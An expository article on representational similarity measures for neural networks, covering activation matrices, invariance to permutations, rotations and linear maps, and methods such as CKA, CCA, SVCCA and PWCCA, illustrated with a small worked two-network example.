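# Representational similarity measures for comparing neural networks

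## What is being compared: activations on a shared set of inputs

An artificial neural network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a series of layers to produce an output, such as the name of an object. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron produces one number per input, called its activation. A layer's activations are the network's representation of the input at that stage. A representational similarity measure compares two networks' representations of the same inputs and returns a single number for how similar they are.

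Comparing outputs alone cannot show whether two networks are alike inside. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with the same architecture from different random initializations, and all four ranked the correct label first for between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation images. The networks could have reached these accuracies through nearly identical solutions or quite different ones. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) distinguish functional similarity, which concerns outputs, from representational similarity, which concerns the activations of inner layers. Two networks can have similar outputs but different representations, or representations that look similar but different outputs. Even when their activations score as highly similar, the networks may compute them through different steps.

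Machine learning researchers use these measures to track how layers change during training, study the effects of extra width or depth, compare supervised with unsupervised training, and design ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) write in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* that similar comparisons between networks and brain recordings help neuroscientists decide which network best models a perceptual process. For example, *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compares activity across the human cortex during scene perception with vision models and language models.

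### The activation matrix

Both networks run on the same n inputs, called the probe set. The experimenter picks a layer of p neurons in the first network and records its activations in a table X, called the activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The second network gives a table Y with rows for the same n inputs and its own number of columns. Convolutional layers, which are common in image networks, produce a grid of values for each input. Klabunde and colleagues mention flattening the grid into one long row, whereas Li and colleagues treated each position in the grid as a further sample, so the size of the table depends partly on how the experimenter handles the grid.

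Only the rows of X and Y have to correspond: row 5 of each matrix, for example, must come from the same input. The matrices can come from networks that differ in architecture, training data and size, or from two layers of one network. The choice of probe set matters because each activation matrix records the layer's responses only to the n inputs in that set.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) presents two ways to read the table. Each row is the whole layer's response to one input, and each column is one neuron's responses to all the inputs.

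Before the comparison, most methods centre the columns by subtracting each neuron's average over the probe set from its activations. The centred matrix is CX, where C = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones. If a neuron's activation is 7.0 for half of the inputs and 7.2 for the other half, its centred values are −0.1 and 0.1. This keeps only the differences between the neuron's responses to different inputs. Centring can change the results of a comparison. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, found that two popular methods that usually give different numbers become largely equivalent once both include centring. From here on, X and Y stand for centred matrices.

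### Why neurons cannot be compared by their position

Subtracting Y from X entry by entry fails as a comparison, even when the two layers have the same width, because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. Neuron 17 in one training run has no special relation to neuron 17 in another. Swapping two neurons within a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing connections, does not change what the network computes. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) also proves that, if the initial weights in each layer are independent draws from one distribution, training is as likely to end at any reordering of a network as at the network itself.

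Li and colleagues found that reordering the neurons of one network only partly matches them to those of another. They computed the correlation between every neuron of one network and every neuron of the other over the whole ImageNet validation set (a standard collection of labelled photographs). They then looked for the best matches, first allowing several neurons to share a partner and then requiring unique pairs. Many first-layer neurons had a nearly perfect counterpart, but others did not. Even when neurons could share a partner, the correlations ranged from close to 1 for the best-matched neurons to about 0.3 for the worst. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear dependence, left seven of the eight best first-layer pairs unchanged, so the choice of statistic does not seem to explain the poor matches.

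Li and colleagues suggest that the networks divide the same information differently among their neurons. One network might use six neurons to represent the range of human faces and another five, so a one-to-one pairing must match the sixth with an unrelated neuron. More generally, they found that groups of neurons in different networks span similar subspaces but along different axes. A neuron in one network may then correspond to a weighted mixture of several neurons in the other, which reordering the neurons cannot account for.

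Widths may also differ, even between networks that compute the same function. Theiss and colleagues describe the simplest case, which is to add a copy of an existing neuron to the layer and split the original's outgoing weight between the two. The output stays the same for every input, but the activation matrix has an extra column.

A useful score therefore has to ignore some differences between X and Y, a property called invariance, and people can disagree about which ones. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) call measuring similarity an ill-defined problem because it is unclear which aspects of a representation a score should focus on. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues covers more than 30 measures.

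### Variance, principal components and the Gram matrix

Nearly all of these measures use the following linear algebra. In a space with one axis per neuron, each input is a point and the probe set is a cloud of n points. Centring moves the mean of the cloud to the origin. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons, given by a list w of p weights whose squares sum to one, and Xw gives the position of every input along that direction. The variance along w measures how widely the inputs spread in that direction. It equals the sum of the squared positions divided by n − 1, or ‖Xw‖²/(n − 1).

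The first principal component is the direction with the most variance. The second has the most variance among all directions at right angles to the first, and the rest follow in the same manner. The singular value decomposition finds them all at once by writing the activation matrix as a product of three matrices:

X = USVᵀ

The columns of V are the principal components, each a list of weights on the p neurons. S is a diagonal matrix of singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, and sᵢ²/(n − 1) is the variance along component i. Each column of U gives the positions of the n inputs along one component, scaled to unit length. U can be compared across networks because its columns have one entry per input and both networks receive the same inputs, whereas V cannot because its entries refer to the neurons of one particular network.

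Kornblith and colleagues illustrate this with two networks that differ only in their random starting weights. They coloured each test image of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by its position on the first two principal components of one network, then plotted the same images on the first two components of the other. The colours stayed in order in the second plot. The comparison covers one layer of one pair of networks, so it is more an illustration than a measurement, but it fits their wider claim that separate training runs tend to agree on the directions of large variance.

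The n-by-n Gram matrix K = XXᵀ allows layers to be compared through relations between inputs instead of between neurons. Its entry Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of the rows of X for inputs i and j, which is the sum over neurons of the product of each neuron's two activations. The entry is large and positive when both inputs push the layer away from its average in the same direction, and negative when they push it in opposite directions. The matrix also determines all distances between inputs, since the squared distance between inputs i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.

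The size of the Gram matrix depends only on the number of inputs, so layers of 64 and 4,096 neurons give matrices of the same shape. The order of the neurons doesn't affect it either. Theiss and colleagues show this by writing the matrix as a sum with one term per neuron, XXᵀ = Σⱼ vⱼvⱼᵀ, where vⱼ is the column of X for neuron j. Reordering the neurons only reorders the terms. The Gram matrix also doesn't depend on how the layer's axes are oriented, because if the singular value decomposition of X is USVᵀ, then XXᵀ = US²Uᵀ, which doesn't contain V.

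### Matching features or comparing relations between inputs

*Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) divides existing measures into two broad groups. Measures in the first group look for a transformation that aligns one network's neurons with the other's, and score how well they fit. The transformation may be a reordering, a rotation or any linear map, and the more transformations a measure allows, the more differences its score ignores. Measures in the second group build an n-by-n table of relations between inputs for each network, such as a Gram matrix or a table of distances, and compare the two tables. They don't need to match neurons across the networks.

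The two approaches are closer than they look, because of an identity that Kornblith and colleagues place at the centre of their paper:

⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F

The left side is the inner product of the two Gram matrices, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is large when pairs of inputs that are alike for the first network are also alike for the second. On the right side, YᵀX contains the inner product of every neuron of Y with every neuron of X, and the squared Frobenius norm ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squares of all its entries. The two sides are equal because the trace of a product (the sum of its diagonal entries) does not change when the last factor moves to the front. The left side, tr(XXᵀYYᵀ), therefore equals tr(YᵀXXᵀY), which is the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX.

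Because the columns are centred, each entry of YᵀX is n − 1 times the covariance between two neurons, one from each network. Comparing how the networks relate inputs is therefore equivalent to measuring how strongly their neurons covary over all possible pairs, without having to match individual neurons. The identity also lets one work with whichever tables are smaller.

Both approaches are older than deep learning. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) traces canonical correlation, which finds the best-correlated weighted sums of two sets of variables, to Hotelling in 1936. Kornblith and colleagues note that the linear form of their own index is equivalent to coefficients that statisticians published in 1951 and 1976. Comparing relations began in psychology, where Shepard and Chipman were comparing patterns of similarity among objects by 1970. Laakso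 and Cottrell (1998) applied the idea to neural networks in *How Can I Know What You Think?*. They were responding to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who doubted that anyone could tell whether two networks with different numbers of nodes represent their inputs in the same way. Laakso and Cottrell proposed measuring the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network and correlating the two lists. In small networks that sorted colour samples into five categories, hidden layers of 3 to 10 neurons had an average correlation of 0.934 with one another, but only 0.232 with the raw inputs. The correlation fell to about 0.3 between networks that received the colours in two different codes, which the researchers attributed to short training. They published a longer journal article in 2000. Neuroscientists faced a similar problem because the units of a computational model do not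 correspond one-to-one with the channels of a brain recording. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) addressed it in *Representational similarity analysis* by comparing tables of dissimilarities.

### The two-network example

A very small case makes the differences between measures visible. Take four inputs and three patterns over them:

- u₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2
- u₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2
- u₃ = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2

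The patterns u₁, u₂ and u₃ each have length one and sum to zero, and any two of them are at right angles. Network A has two neurons, with columns 3u₁ and u₂. Network B also has two, with columns 3u₁ and u₃. The columns are already centred because each pattern sums to zero.

| Input | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1 |
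| 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

In both networks the singular values are 3 and 1, so the first principal component holds nine tenths of the variance and the second holds one tenth. The first component is identical in the two networks, but the second is uncorrelated between them. In the plane, both networks place the four inputs on the corners of the same rectangle, three units long and one unit high, but with inputs 3 and 4 swapped.

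The Gram matrices differ just as little. Both have 2.5 along the diagonal and 2.0 for the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4). In network A, the entries for the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 4) are −2.0 and those for (1, 4) and (2, 3) are −2.5; in network B, these values are swapped. Multiplying matching entries of the two matrices and summing the products gives 81. The neuron-by-neuron matrix BᵀA has one nonzero entry, the 9 from the shared column 3u₁, and the square of that entry is also 81.

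The label in the last column follows u₂. A linear readout (a weighted sum of the neurons plus a constant) recovers it perfectly from network A by doubling the activation of neuron 2. No linear readout from network B has a lower squared error than a constant guess of zero, because u₂ is at right angles to both columns. No straight line can separate the two classes in network B either, because each class occupies two opposite corners of the rectangle. Network B still contains the information, but extracting it takes a nonlinear step, such as multiplying the two neurons' activations, which gives a positive product for inputs 1 and 3 and a negative one for inputs 2 and 4. A label that follows u₃ can be recovered linearly from network B but not from network A.

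## Which differences a measure should ignore

A similarity measure is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to the activations never changes the score. Klabunde and colleagues write the condition for a set of transformations as s(X, Y) = s(φ(X), φ′(Y)), where X and Y are the two networks' activations and φ and φ′ are any two members of the set. If some member of the set turns X into Y, the measure must give the pair the same score as X compared with itself, so the choice of invariance determines which representations count as the same.

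Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, require the set of ignored transformations to be a group. The set must include the transformation that changes nothing, applying any two members in succession must be equivalent to applying a single member, and every member must have an inverse in the set. These conditions make "the same representation" consistent, so that if X counts as the same as Y, and Y as the same as Z, then X counts as the same as Z.

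### From reordering neurons to any reversible change

The smallest group in common use contains the permutations, or reorderings, of the neurons. Ignoring the order is usually harmless because the numbering is arbitrary. Flattened convolutional layers are an exception, because their columns also stand for positions in the image. Williams and colleagues use toy images to illustrate that a measure that ignores column order can't distinguish coherent images from copies whose pixels have all been scrambled in the same way.

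Orthogonal transformations add rotations and reflections. Multiplying a layer's activations by an orthogonal matrix Q, and the next layer's weights by the inverse of Q, preserves the network's output and the distances between inputs but changes the roles of individual neurons. In network A of the two-network example, neuron 2 has a correlation of 1 with the label. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the two neurons are (3u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (−3u₁ + u₂)/√2, and each has a correlation of only 0.32 with the label. A rotation-invariant measure treats the two versions as identical, so it can't show whether a network has a neuron dedicated to the label.

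Isotropic scaling multiplies all activations by the same positive number. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero and keeps positive ones. Doubling all incoming weights and biases of a ReLU layer doubles its activations, and halving its outgoing weights then restores the network's output. A measure that ignores isotropic scaling misses only differences in the overall size of the activations.

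Invertible linear transformations can also stretch some directions more than others. Tripling the activation of neuron 2 in network A and dividing its outgoing weights by three turns the rectangle of inputs into a square. The output stays the same, but the share of variance along the label's direction rises from one tenth to one half. A measure that is invariant to all invertible linear transformations therefore can't detect how much variance a layer has along each direction, as long as it has some.

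The largest group contains every reversible map, including nonlinear ones. One such map flips the sign of neuron 2 whenever neuron 1 is negative, which turns network A exactly into network B. Applying the map twice restores the original, so it is reversible. A and B would be identical under a measure with this invariance, even though a linear readout can recover the label only from A.

Mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, has this invariance. Kornblith and colleagues consider it useless for comparing whole representations. Both representations are deterministic functions of the same input, so the mutual information between them can't exceed what either one shares with the input. In a fully invertible network, it equals the entropy of the input for every pair of layers, so by this measure the first layer is as similar to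 the last as it is to the second. In the two-network example, with four equally likely inputs, A and B share 2 bits, but any two networks that map the four inputs to four different points would also share 2 bits, even with random weights.

Flexible alignment maps cause a similar problem. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) warns that a deep network trained to map one representation onto another can produce the target's structure from an unrelated source, in which case the score measures the capacity of the map.

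A measure can ignore some nonlinear transformations without ignoring all of them. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, compare a flat sheet with the same sheet rolled up. Rolling preserves distances along the sheet but changes straight-line distances, so the two score as dissimilar under Procrustes distance and CKA. Their measure ignores the rolling but still detects stretching along the sheet. It requires the derivatives of each network with respect to its inputs, or estimates of them, which an activation matrix alone does not provide.

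### The dispute over linear invariance

Machine learning researchers have argued most about whether a measure should ignore invertible linear transformations. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Maithra Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that it should, because a following linear layer could reverse them. Suppose the next layer takes the representation X and computes σ(XW + β), where W holds its weights, β its biases and σ is a nonlinear function. Replacing X with XM and W with M⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix M, leaves the layer's output unchanged because XMM⁻¹W = XW.

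Kornblith and colleagues object that this argument applies only to a finished network. Linear transformations also affect training. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error, and even in a linear model it learns fastest along the input directions with the most variance. If training stops early, the result depends on these variances.

Consider a linear readout from network A, trained by gradient descent from zero weights with a learning rate of 0.1 and half the summed squared error as its loss. Each step multiplies the remaining error in the weight on neuron 1 by 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.1, and on neuron 2 by 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9. After ten steps, the readout fits a label that follows u₁ almost perfectly, but the weight for a label that follows u₂ is still 35% short. Tripling neuron 2's activations removes this gap. Rotating the activations does not change the readout's predictions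 at any step, which is one reason Kornblith and colleagues accept orthogonal invariance. For nonlinear networks, they make the weaker claim that fixed rotations of the activations leave the distribution of training trajectories unchanged if the distribution of the initial weights is rotationally symmetric.

They also argue that scale carries information. The large principal components, which tend to recur across training runs, largely determine the distances between inputs. These distances are useful, for example, in style transfer, which redraws one image in the style of another. A linearly invariant measure gives no extra weight to agreement on the large components. A third network with columns 3u₃ and u₂ shares with network A only the direction that holds a tenth of the variance, whereas B shares with A the one that holds nine tenths. But any linearly invariant measure that treats all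 inputs alike must give both pairs the same score, because swapping inputs 2 and 3 exchanges u₁ and u₂.

Their third objection is a theorem. Let X and Y be n-by-p matrices of rank n, so that no row is a weighted sum of the other rows. This requires at least as many neurons as inputs. If a similarity measure s satisfies s(X, Z) = s(XM, Z) for every invertible p-by-p matrix M and every Z, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z. The measure therefore gives any two representations of this kind the same score against any third, whatever the networks have learned.

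The proof constructs a matrix M that turns X into Y:

1. The n rows of X are linearly independent, so one can add p − n further rows to obtain an invertible p-by-p matrix X′. The same works for Y and gives Y′.
2. Let M = X′⁻¹Y′. M is invertible because it is a product of invertible matrices.
3. Then X′M = Y′, and the first n rows of this equation are XM = Y.
4. By invariance, s(X, Z) = s(XM, Z) = s(Y, Z).

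Centring lowers the threshold by one, because the columns of a centred matrix sum to zero. Its rank is therefore at most n − 1, and all centred matrices of that rank have the same column space. With four inputs, three neurons are enough. If network A gains a third neuron with activations 0.01u₃, and network B gains one with activations 0.01u₂, each new neuron holds about one part in 100,000 of the variance. Multiplying A's third neuron by 100 and its second by 0.01, then swapping the two, gives B exactly, so the networks are identical under every linearly invariant measure.

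Layers are often wider than the probe set. A convolutional layer with 96 channels on a 32-by-32 grid has 98,304 values per image when flattened, while the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images. Kornblith and colleagues find it unnatural that a measure could require more examples than the network was trained on. The theorem doesn't apply to narrow layers with large probe sets, so the argument against linear invariance in those cases depends on scale being informative.

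A measure that ignores rotations, reflections and the scale of each neuron separately must ignore every invertible linear transformation. The singular value decomposition writes any such transformation as a rotation or reflection, a separate rescaling of each axis, and another rotation or reflection. A measure that ignores each of these steps also ignores their product. A rotation-invariant measure that is still sensitive to other stretches can therefore ignore only uniform scaling.

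A measure can give scale more or less weight. Williams and colleagues shrink the long directions by an amount that depends on a parameter α, then look for the best rotation. At α = 1, the two columns in network A have lengths 3 and 1. At α = 0.5 the lengths are 2 and 1, and at α = 0 both are 1. Only α = 0 gives full linear invariance.

In vision networks, stretching representations as well as rotating them seems to improve their alignment little. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, aligned the layers of dozens of models by matching neurons, by the best orthogonal transformation and by linear regression. Regression aligned them only marginally better than the orthogonal transformation. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) cites a similar result from 2021 for the later layers of convolutional networks with different initializations.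 *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) proves that if two models approximately agree on the inner products between inputs (the Gram matrix), an orthogonal transformation can align them closely. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) restricts its alignment to orthogonal maps because a general linear map can absorb differences in scale and reshape the covariance.

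### Are the neuron axes special?

Orthogonal invariance has critics too. Khosla and Williams (2023) point out in *Soft Matching Distance* that functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately, so the neuron axes differ from other directions in the space. Researchers call these axes a privileged basis, which *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) traces to the activation function or other functions in the network.

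A rotation applied before ReLU can't, in general, be replaced by a matrix applied after it. For example, ReLU maps both (1, −1) and (1, −3) to (1, 0). Rotating the points by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0) and (2.83, −1.41), which ReLU maps to (1.41, 0) and (2.83, 0). Without the rotation, ReLU merges the two points, and no later matrix can separate them.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) studies which invertible matrices M satisfy σ(Mx) = Nσ(x) for some invertible matrix N. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) restates a theorem that, for a broad class of nonlinear functions σ, M can only reorder the neurons and rescale each one separately. For ReLU, the scaling factors must be positive. *Relative Representations* (2024) uses these symmetries to explain why networks with different initializations develop similarly structured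 representations.

The next layer's weights can undo a rotation of the activations, but a ReLU layer generally can't produce the rotated activations, since some of them would be negative. This weakens the argument that a measure should ignore rotations because the next layer can undo them. The exact symmetries of a ReLU layer also don't fit the usual sequence of groups, because they include rescaling each neuron separately but exclude most rotations. Klabunde and colleagues list a variant of Procrustes distance for this symmetry group.

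Experiments can test whether training makes use of the special axes. Khosla and Williams began with the 64 first-layer filters of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Many of these filters detect edges at particular orientations. After a random rotation mixes the filters together, hardly any edge detectors remain, yet the two sets of responses, before the nonlinearity, are equivalent under CKA, canonical correlation and Procrustes distance.

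They then tested deeper layers by gradually rotating one network's activations from the original axes to random ones, while measuring how well its neurons matched those of a second network. The match declined steadily, which would not happen if the networks shared only their geometry. The decline appeared in early and late layers, between training runs, between two architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16), and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Kapoor and colleagues likewise found that matching individual neurons gave lower scores than aligning networks by rotation, but the scores were still clearly above chance.

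These results show a shared preference for certain axes, which is much weaker than a one-to-one correspondence of neurons. One popular sign of correspondence is linear mode connectivity, meaning that the loss stays low along a straight line between the weights of two networks. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found that this test overstates the similarity of neurons in some respects, partly because wider networks do better on it for other reasons. It also found strong evidence that only certain bases lead to good representations, which fits the view that the axes matter.

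*Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers an explanation based on the task. It proves that if two sufficiently minimal networks solve a sufficiently hard task, and adjacent layers match up to a linear transformation, then their individual neurons must match too. Under those conditions, the strict and permissive groups would agree on which networks are equivalent. Ordinary networks are often far larger than necessary, so it is unclear how closely they meet these conditions. Kapoor and colleagues also found that most alignment up to rotation appeared within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), before the networks had become accurate. They attribute this early alignment more to the input statistics and the architecture than to how the networks finally solve the task.

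### Residual streams and normalization layers

The argument from ReLU doesn't apply to every part of a network. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Each block takes this vector as input through weight matrices and adds its output back to it. No elementwise nonlinearity acts on the stream, so we might expect its axes to be arbitrary.

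de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this on 12 language models from six families. They ran the models on 627 sentences, paired each neuron of one model with its best-correlated neuron in another, and measured the correlation on sentences that had played no part in the pairing. Comparing Pythia-160M, a small language model, with the others gave an average correlation of 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was positive for all 12 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.016 to 0.027. The best rotation they could find did far better than the original axes, so most of the shared structure does not lie along them.

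The effect is consistent but small, and it seems to come from training. In smaller Pythia models that differed only in seed and data order, the gap averaged 0.003 at initialization, not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 after training. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the Adam optimizer may be the cause, because it scales each weight's update separately, but they did not test this. They add that vision networks come much closer to the best achievable alignment on their original axes. Rotation invariance probably discards less information in a language model's residual stream than in a convolutional layer.

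Normalization layers, which keep activations in a stable range, affect which transformations leave a network's function unchanged. Root-mean-square normalization divides a token's vector by a multiple of its length. Rotation preserves length, so rotating the vector before or after normalization gives the same result. Layer normalization also subtracts the average over neurons, so this holds only for rotations that commute with the subtraction. Both methods usually then multiply each neuron's activation by a learned factor, which the next weight matrix can absorb.

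Batch normalization standardizes each neuron separately over a batch of inputs, so its effect depends on the axes. In network A, it shrinks neuron 1 relative to neuron 2, which turns the rectangle into a square. After a 45-degree rotation, the two neurons have equal variance, so batch normalization divides both by the same number and the rectangle keeps its shape.

The learned scaling factors can themselves contain structure. Kornblith and colleagues used 75,804 tokens to compare sublayers of Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. With activations taken just after the learned scaling, CKA showed a checkerboard pattern in which attention sublayers resembled each other and feed-forward sublayers resembled each other. Canonical correlation gave the same scores before and after the scaling, so it could not show this pattern, though it still matched corresponding sublayers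 of different networks well.

### Choosing an invariance

The table below gives the invariances of the main measures, based largely on the overviews by Kornblith and colleagues and by Klabunde and colleagues. All of them ignore the order of the neurons. This includes PWCCA, whose weights are sums over neurons and so don't depend on their order, although Klabunde and colleagues list it as an exception.

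| Measure | What it compares | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft matching distance | Individual neurons, after the best pairing | No | If normalized | No |
| Procrustes distance | Activations, after the best rotation | Yes | If normalized | No |
| Normalized Bures similarity | The same, as a cosine | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linear CKA | Gram matrices | Yes | Yes | No |
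| Correlation of Euclidean RDMs | Distances between inputs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap | Each input's closest neighbours | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linear regression | Variance in one network that the other predicts | Yes | Yes | In the predicting network only |
| PWCCA | Canonical correlations, weighted by importance | No | Yes | No |
| SVCCA | Canonical correlations of the large components | Yes | Yes | Only if the same subspace remains |
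| Mean canonical correlation | Best-correlated weighted sums of neurons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mutual information | Shared information | Yes | Yes | Yes, and any other invertible map |

Which differences a measure should ignore depends on the research question. If inputs far outnumber neurons, linear invariance suits the question of whether the best linear readouts from two layers could extract the same labels. Comparing which inputs each layer places close together requires a measure that ignores rotations but not stretches. Research on individual neurons requires a measure that ignores only their order, and so does research on representations whose axes have a known meaning. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations with an axis that runs from "bright" to "dark".

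The choice of which differences to ignore can change a study's conclusion. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with human brain activity in three visual pathways. Linear regression gave similar scores to the combinations of model and pathway. Soft matching, which ignores only the order and overall scale of the neurons, scored convolutional networks higher than transformers as models of the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition. By this measure, all the classifiers also fitted the ventral pathway better than the other two. Khosla and Williams note that this agrees with what neuroscientists would expect, but the agreement is only weak evidence that soft matching, the stricter measure, is more accurate.

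## Canonical correlation and its variants SVCCA and PWCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) pairs weighted sums of neurons instead of single neurons. It first finds the pair of weighted sums, one from each network, that correlate most highly over the probe set. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the narrower layer has no directions left. The weights can take any values, which gives CCA the linear invariance discussed in the previous section. Researchers had used CCA to compare models with brain recordings and to build multilingual word embeddings before Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) applied it to deep networks in *SVCCA*.

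### From activation matrices to canonical correlations

Let X have p₁ columns and Y have p₂, with p₁ ≤ p₂ and no column a weighted sum of the others in its matrix. The i-th canonical correlation is

ρᵢ = max corr(Xw, Yv)

over all lists of weights w and v for which Xw and Yv are uncorrelated with the earlier choices from their own networks. A singular value decomposition finds all the correlations at once:

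1. Orthonormalize each matrix. Replace the columns of X with columns Q_X that span the same space but have length one and are at right angles to each other. The matrix U from the singular value decomposition of X will do. Find Q_Y in the same way.
2. Write each weighted sum in terms of the new columns. Every Xw equals Q_X a for some list a, and every Yv equals Q_Y b. If a and b have length one, the correlation between the two sums is bᵀQ_YᵀQ_X a.
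3. Take the singular values of Q_YᵀQ_X. The largest is the highest value that this product can reach, so it equals ρ₁. The others are ρ₂, ρ₃ and so on, and the singular vectors give the weights.

Each canonical correlation lies between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that some pattern over the inputs is present in both layers, while 0 means that the pattern from X is uncorrelated with every neuron of Y.

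To get a single score, researchers take either the mean of the correlations or the mean of their squares:

ρ̄ = (1/p₁) Σᵢ ρᵢ = ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖_* / p₁

R²_CCA = (1/p₁) Σᵢ ρᵢ² = ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖²_F / p₁

Here ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Squaring lowers the contribution of moderate correlations. For example, correlations of 0.9 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.6 but a mean square of 0.45. Kornblith and colleagues note that the mean square is also called Yanai's GCD measure in statistics, and that several statistical packages report p₁ times this value as Pillai's trace.

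In the two-network example, Q_A has columns u₁ and u₂, and Q_B has columns u₁ and u₃. The matrix Q_BᵀQ_A contains a 1 for the shared pattern u₁ and zeros elsewhere, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0. Both summaries equal 0.5.

### Why weak directions count as much as strong ones

Orthonormalizing discards the singular values of X and Y, and with them all information about how much the inputs spread along each direction. Kornblith and colleagues make this visible by writing the mean square in terms of the columns uᵢ of U_X and u′ⱼ of U_Y:

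R²_CCA = (1/p₁) Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨uᵢ, u′ⱼ⟩²

The formula does not include variance, so dividing the activations of neuron 2 in network A by 1,000 would leave the CCA score for A and B at 0.5. The tiny third neurons added to A and B in the previous section raise the score from 0.5 to 1.

This is a practical problem if the weak directions are mostly noise. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, compared layers during training with the same layers at the end. Many canonical correlations were still changing after the network's performance had levelled off. They also compared an early point in training with the midpoint and picked out the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched directions. The best-matched directions stayed stable through the rest of training, while the worst-matched ones kept changing. They concluded that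 the unstable directions were probably noise that the task did not require.

Suppose two layers of 200 neurons share 50 directions exactly, and the other 150 are unrelated. Apart from chance correlations, mean CCA is 50/200 = 0.25, whether the other 150 directions are faint noise or carry most of what the networks have learned. Raghu and colleagues use a similar case to argue that CCA needs a preliminary step to determine how many directions matter.

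### SVCCA: drop the weak directions first

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) removes the low-variance components and then runs CCA on the rest:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of each centred activation matrix.
2. Choose a threshold t, usually 0.99. For each network, keep the smallest number k of components whose variance reaches that share of the total: s₁² + … + s_k² ≥ t Σᵢ sᵢ².
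3. Find the singular values of Ũ_YᵀŨ_X, where Ũ_X and Ũ_Y contain only the columns of U_X and U_Y for the components kept. These are the canonical correlations.
4. Divide their sum by the smaller of the two numbers of components.

At a threshold of 99%, both components of A and B remain, so SVCCA gives 0.5, the same as plain CCA. A threshold low enough to keep only the first component reduces each network to u₁, and the score is 1.0. In the 200-neuron case, removing 150 noise directions from each layer raises the score from 0.25 to 1. If those directions were instead useful and had high variance, SVCCA would keep them and the score would stay at 0.25.

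Raghu and colleagues describe the threshold in their text as a share of variance, but the formula in their appendix sums the singular values without squaring them. For example, the first component of A has 90% of the variance but only 75% of the sum of singular values. At a threshold of 80%, the variance rule keeps one component and gives 1.0, while the appendix rule keeps two and gives 0.5.

Stretching a layer along one direction can change its SVCCA score by changing which components SVCCA keeps. Multiplying neuron 2 of network A by nine makes u₂ the dominant pattern, with 90% of the variance. With an 80% variance threshold, SVCCA then reduces A to u₂ but still reduces B to u₁, and the score falls from 1 to 0. In trained networks the effect can be slight. Raghu and colleagues found nearly perfect similarity between batch normalization layers and the layers just before them, and attributed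 the small shortfall to a change in which directions made up 99% of the variance.

### PWCCA: weight the correlations

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Morcos and colleagues introduced, keeps all the directions but gives them different weights. Let hᵢ be the i-th canonical variable of X, meaning the weighted sum of X's neurons in the i-th pair, scaled to length one. Its weight is the sum of its absolute inner products with the neurons xⱼ of X:

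αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ

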